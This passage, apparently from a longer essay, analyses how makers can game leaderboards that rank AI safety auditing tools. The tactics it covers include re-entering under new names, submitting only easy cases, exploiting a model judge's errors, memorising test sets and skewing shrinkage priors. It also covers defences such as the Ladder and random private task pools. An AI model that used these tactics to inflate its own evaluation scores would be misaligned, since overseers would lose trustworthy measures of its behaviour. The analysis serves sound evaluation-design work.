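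Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem for online communities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If people can change names freely, communities have to distrust newcomers somewhat, because otherwise anyone could misbehave and return with a clean record. This distrust also hurts honest newcomers. Suppose half of all new names in the running example belonged to tools that had scored below average and started again. The true hit rates of those restarted tools would average about 0.56, so the right starting score for any new name would be about 0.58 instead of 0.60.

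Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees and identities that people can't replace. A leaderboard could require each tool to be listed under a registered company or a named person. This would exclude some anonymous researchers, and a company can still get a new identity by registering another company.

### Easy cases and known tests

When makers choose which findings to submit for checking, they can submit only the easy ones. Suppose a tool finds planted flattery 90% of the time and planted sabotage 30% of the time. On an equal mix, it scores 60%. If its maker submits only the results on flattery, it scores 90% without having improved. A leaderboard can prevent this by assigning the cases and counting a missing answer as wrong, but that also penalises an honest maker whose tool is designed for one kind of fault.

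A scoring rule can leave out cases it should count. One of Arena's measures for AI agents was whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that was right the first time earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it can judge.

If a model judge assigns the labels, a maker can tune a tool to the judge's mistakes. The judge in the earlier example accepts 20% of wrong reports and gives a tool with a true hit rate of 0.60 a score of 0.62. If the maker learns to phrase wrong reports so that the judge accepts half of them, the score rises to 0.74. More verdicts from the same judge would not correct this error, so someone has to check a random sample of that tool's reports by hand.

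A maker who has the test cases can game the ranking without the judge's help. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained tiny language models on nine of the ten public test sets in the HELM-lite benchmark. One with 69 million parameters beat the best listed model on all nine, including 88.5% against 80.9% on MMLU. It scored zero on the tenth set, which they had left out of its training. They built these models to cheat as openly as possible, so the result shows how far memorising can raise a score but is little evidence of how often companies do it.

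### Counting every entry

The most direct defence against repeated entries is to publish all of them, or at least their number. If the 27 copies appeared together, a reader could see that most scored near 0.60. For variants that really differ, a hierarchical model could shrink each one's score towards its maker's average as well as the group's.

Limiting entries also helps. With three copies instead of 27, the best would average about 0.68 rather than 0.80. Rescoring the chosen copy on fresh labels would bring its average back to 0.60, provided the maker can't discard a disappointing result and try again.

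But companies have legitimate reasons to test privately. Arena tells its users that these tests let public feedback influence which models a company pursues. If every early failure became public, some makers would test less, or test through a company with another name.

### Revealing a score only when it is clearly better

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that gives competitors less to work with. They had machine-learning competitions in mind, where teams submit many versions and the organiser scores them all on the same hidden labels. The method has three steps:

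1. Score the new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the team's previous best score by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best score again.

A team therefore can't use small changes in its score to fit its next submission to the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n labels, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log k/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can make the error grow like √(k/n), which increases much faster with k.

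They tested this on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, using an attack that submits random guesses and combines them according to their scores. The ordinary leaderboard soon gave the combined entry a score far better than chance, although the same entry did no better than chance on 8,000 other cases. The Ladder's error was no larger than they would expect from the luckiest of the random guesses.

In a real photo-rating competition with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking because the teams had hardly overfitted.

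The guarantee is nearly useless for a safety tool with 25 labels, because the bound for 27 submissions is about 0.5 even without its constant factor. A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin requires an improvement of about one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. If the first of the 27 copies got 15 cases right and the copies' results were independent, a later copy would need to get 19 right. The chance that at least one of the other 26 copies would do so is about 86%.

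*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a later version that adds randomness. Its error falls like 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), which helps mainly when there are many labels.

Competitors can also weaken the Ladder by opening new accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that tracks each place on the leaderboard instead of each team, so no one needs to know who owns an account. Under either version, an honest maker whose tool improves by 2 or 3 points may see no change in its score.

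### Hidden, changing and random tests

Keeping test cases hidden prevents the kind of memorising that Hasan and colleagues demonstrated, but makes it harder for outsiders to check the labels. Hidden cases become known over time, so the tester has to replace them, which takes a lot of work when the cases are planted behaviours.

A maker who never sees the cases may still know which kinds of fault the test covers. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for companies that train AI models. It proves that a tester who always uses a known, fixed set of tasks can't count on good performance on other important tasks. It proposes drawing the tasks at random from a private pool, because a company that doesn't know what is in the pool does best by preparing for everything it thinks might be there.

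How well this works depends on what the company believes. If it expects each task with a probability that matches the task's importance to society, its best choice is also the best one for society. Otherwise, the loss is at most

4 × B × (distance between the company's beliefs and the tasks' real importance)

Here B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task, and the distance ranges from 0 to 1. If scores also range from 0 to 1, the bound guarantees nothing once the distance exceeds 0.25.

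Testing on one random task gives a very noisy score, but testing on more tasks reveals more of the pool. After t rounds with k tasks each, from F possible tasks, the bound becomes 4B × kt/(kt + F), assuming the company started with the right beliefs. With 400 possible tasks and eight per round, the bound guarantees nothing after about 17 rounds.

Truong and colleagues show that the tester can limit the damage by adding tasks in areas the pool covers poorly, such as those behind user complaints. They simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a tester who at first knew of only half the relevant skills. Without new tasks, the company specialised more and more in what the test covered, whereas with them the loss rose at first and then fell. The simulated companies always chose the best response to their beliefs, so the simulation can't show how real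 companies would behave.

Keeping a test broad also takes work. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, the larger benchmark behind HELM-lite, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Choosing test behaviours at random brings back luck. If a tool's success rates on AuditBench's 14 behaviours had a standard deviation of 30 points, testing it on four of them chosen at random would give its average success rate a standard error of about 13 points, even with unlimited runs.

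### Gaming the shrinkage itself

Shrinkage calculates its group average and spread from the tools on the leaderboard, so a maker can change both by adding entries. Suppose a new tool gets 8 of 10 answers right and an established one gets 140 of 200. In the running example, their shrunk scores are 0.64 and 0.68. The new tool's maker then adds twenty entries with true hit rates of 0.80, perhaps simple tools that handle only easy cases.

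The group average rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The true hit rates also look more spread out, so the number of imaginary labels falls from 36.5 to about 15. Both changes help the new tool because its record is short. Its shrunk score rises to 0.74, while the established tool's rises only to 0.70.

An established maker can do the reverse with mediocre tools, which are easier to build. Suppose its tool has 136 right answers out of 200 and a newcomer's has 21 out of 25, so their shrunk scores are 0.67 and 0.70. Adding 40 entries with true hit rates of 0.60 makes the tools look more alike without changing the average. The number of imaginary labels therefore rises to about 111, and the newcomer's score drops to 0.64, behind the established tool's 0.65.

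The leaderboard's operator can prevent both tricks by counting only one entry per maker when estimating the average and spread, as long as makers can't easily enter under new names. The operator could instead fix the prior before entries open, using results from an earlier leaderboard. Extra entries then can't change the prior, but it may be out of date if tools have improved since, and good new tools would need more labels to reach the top.
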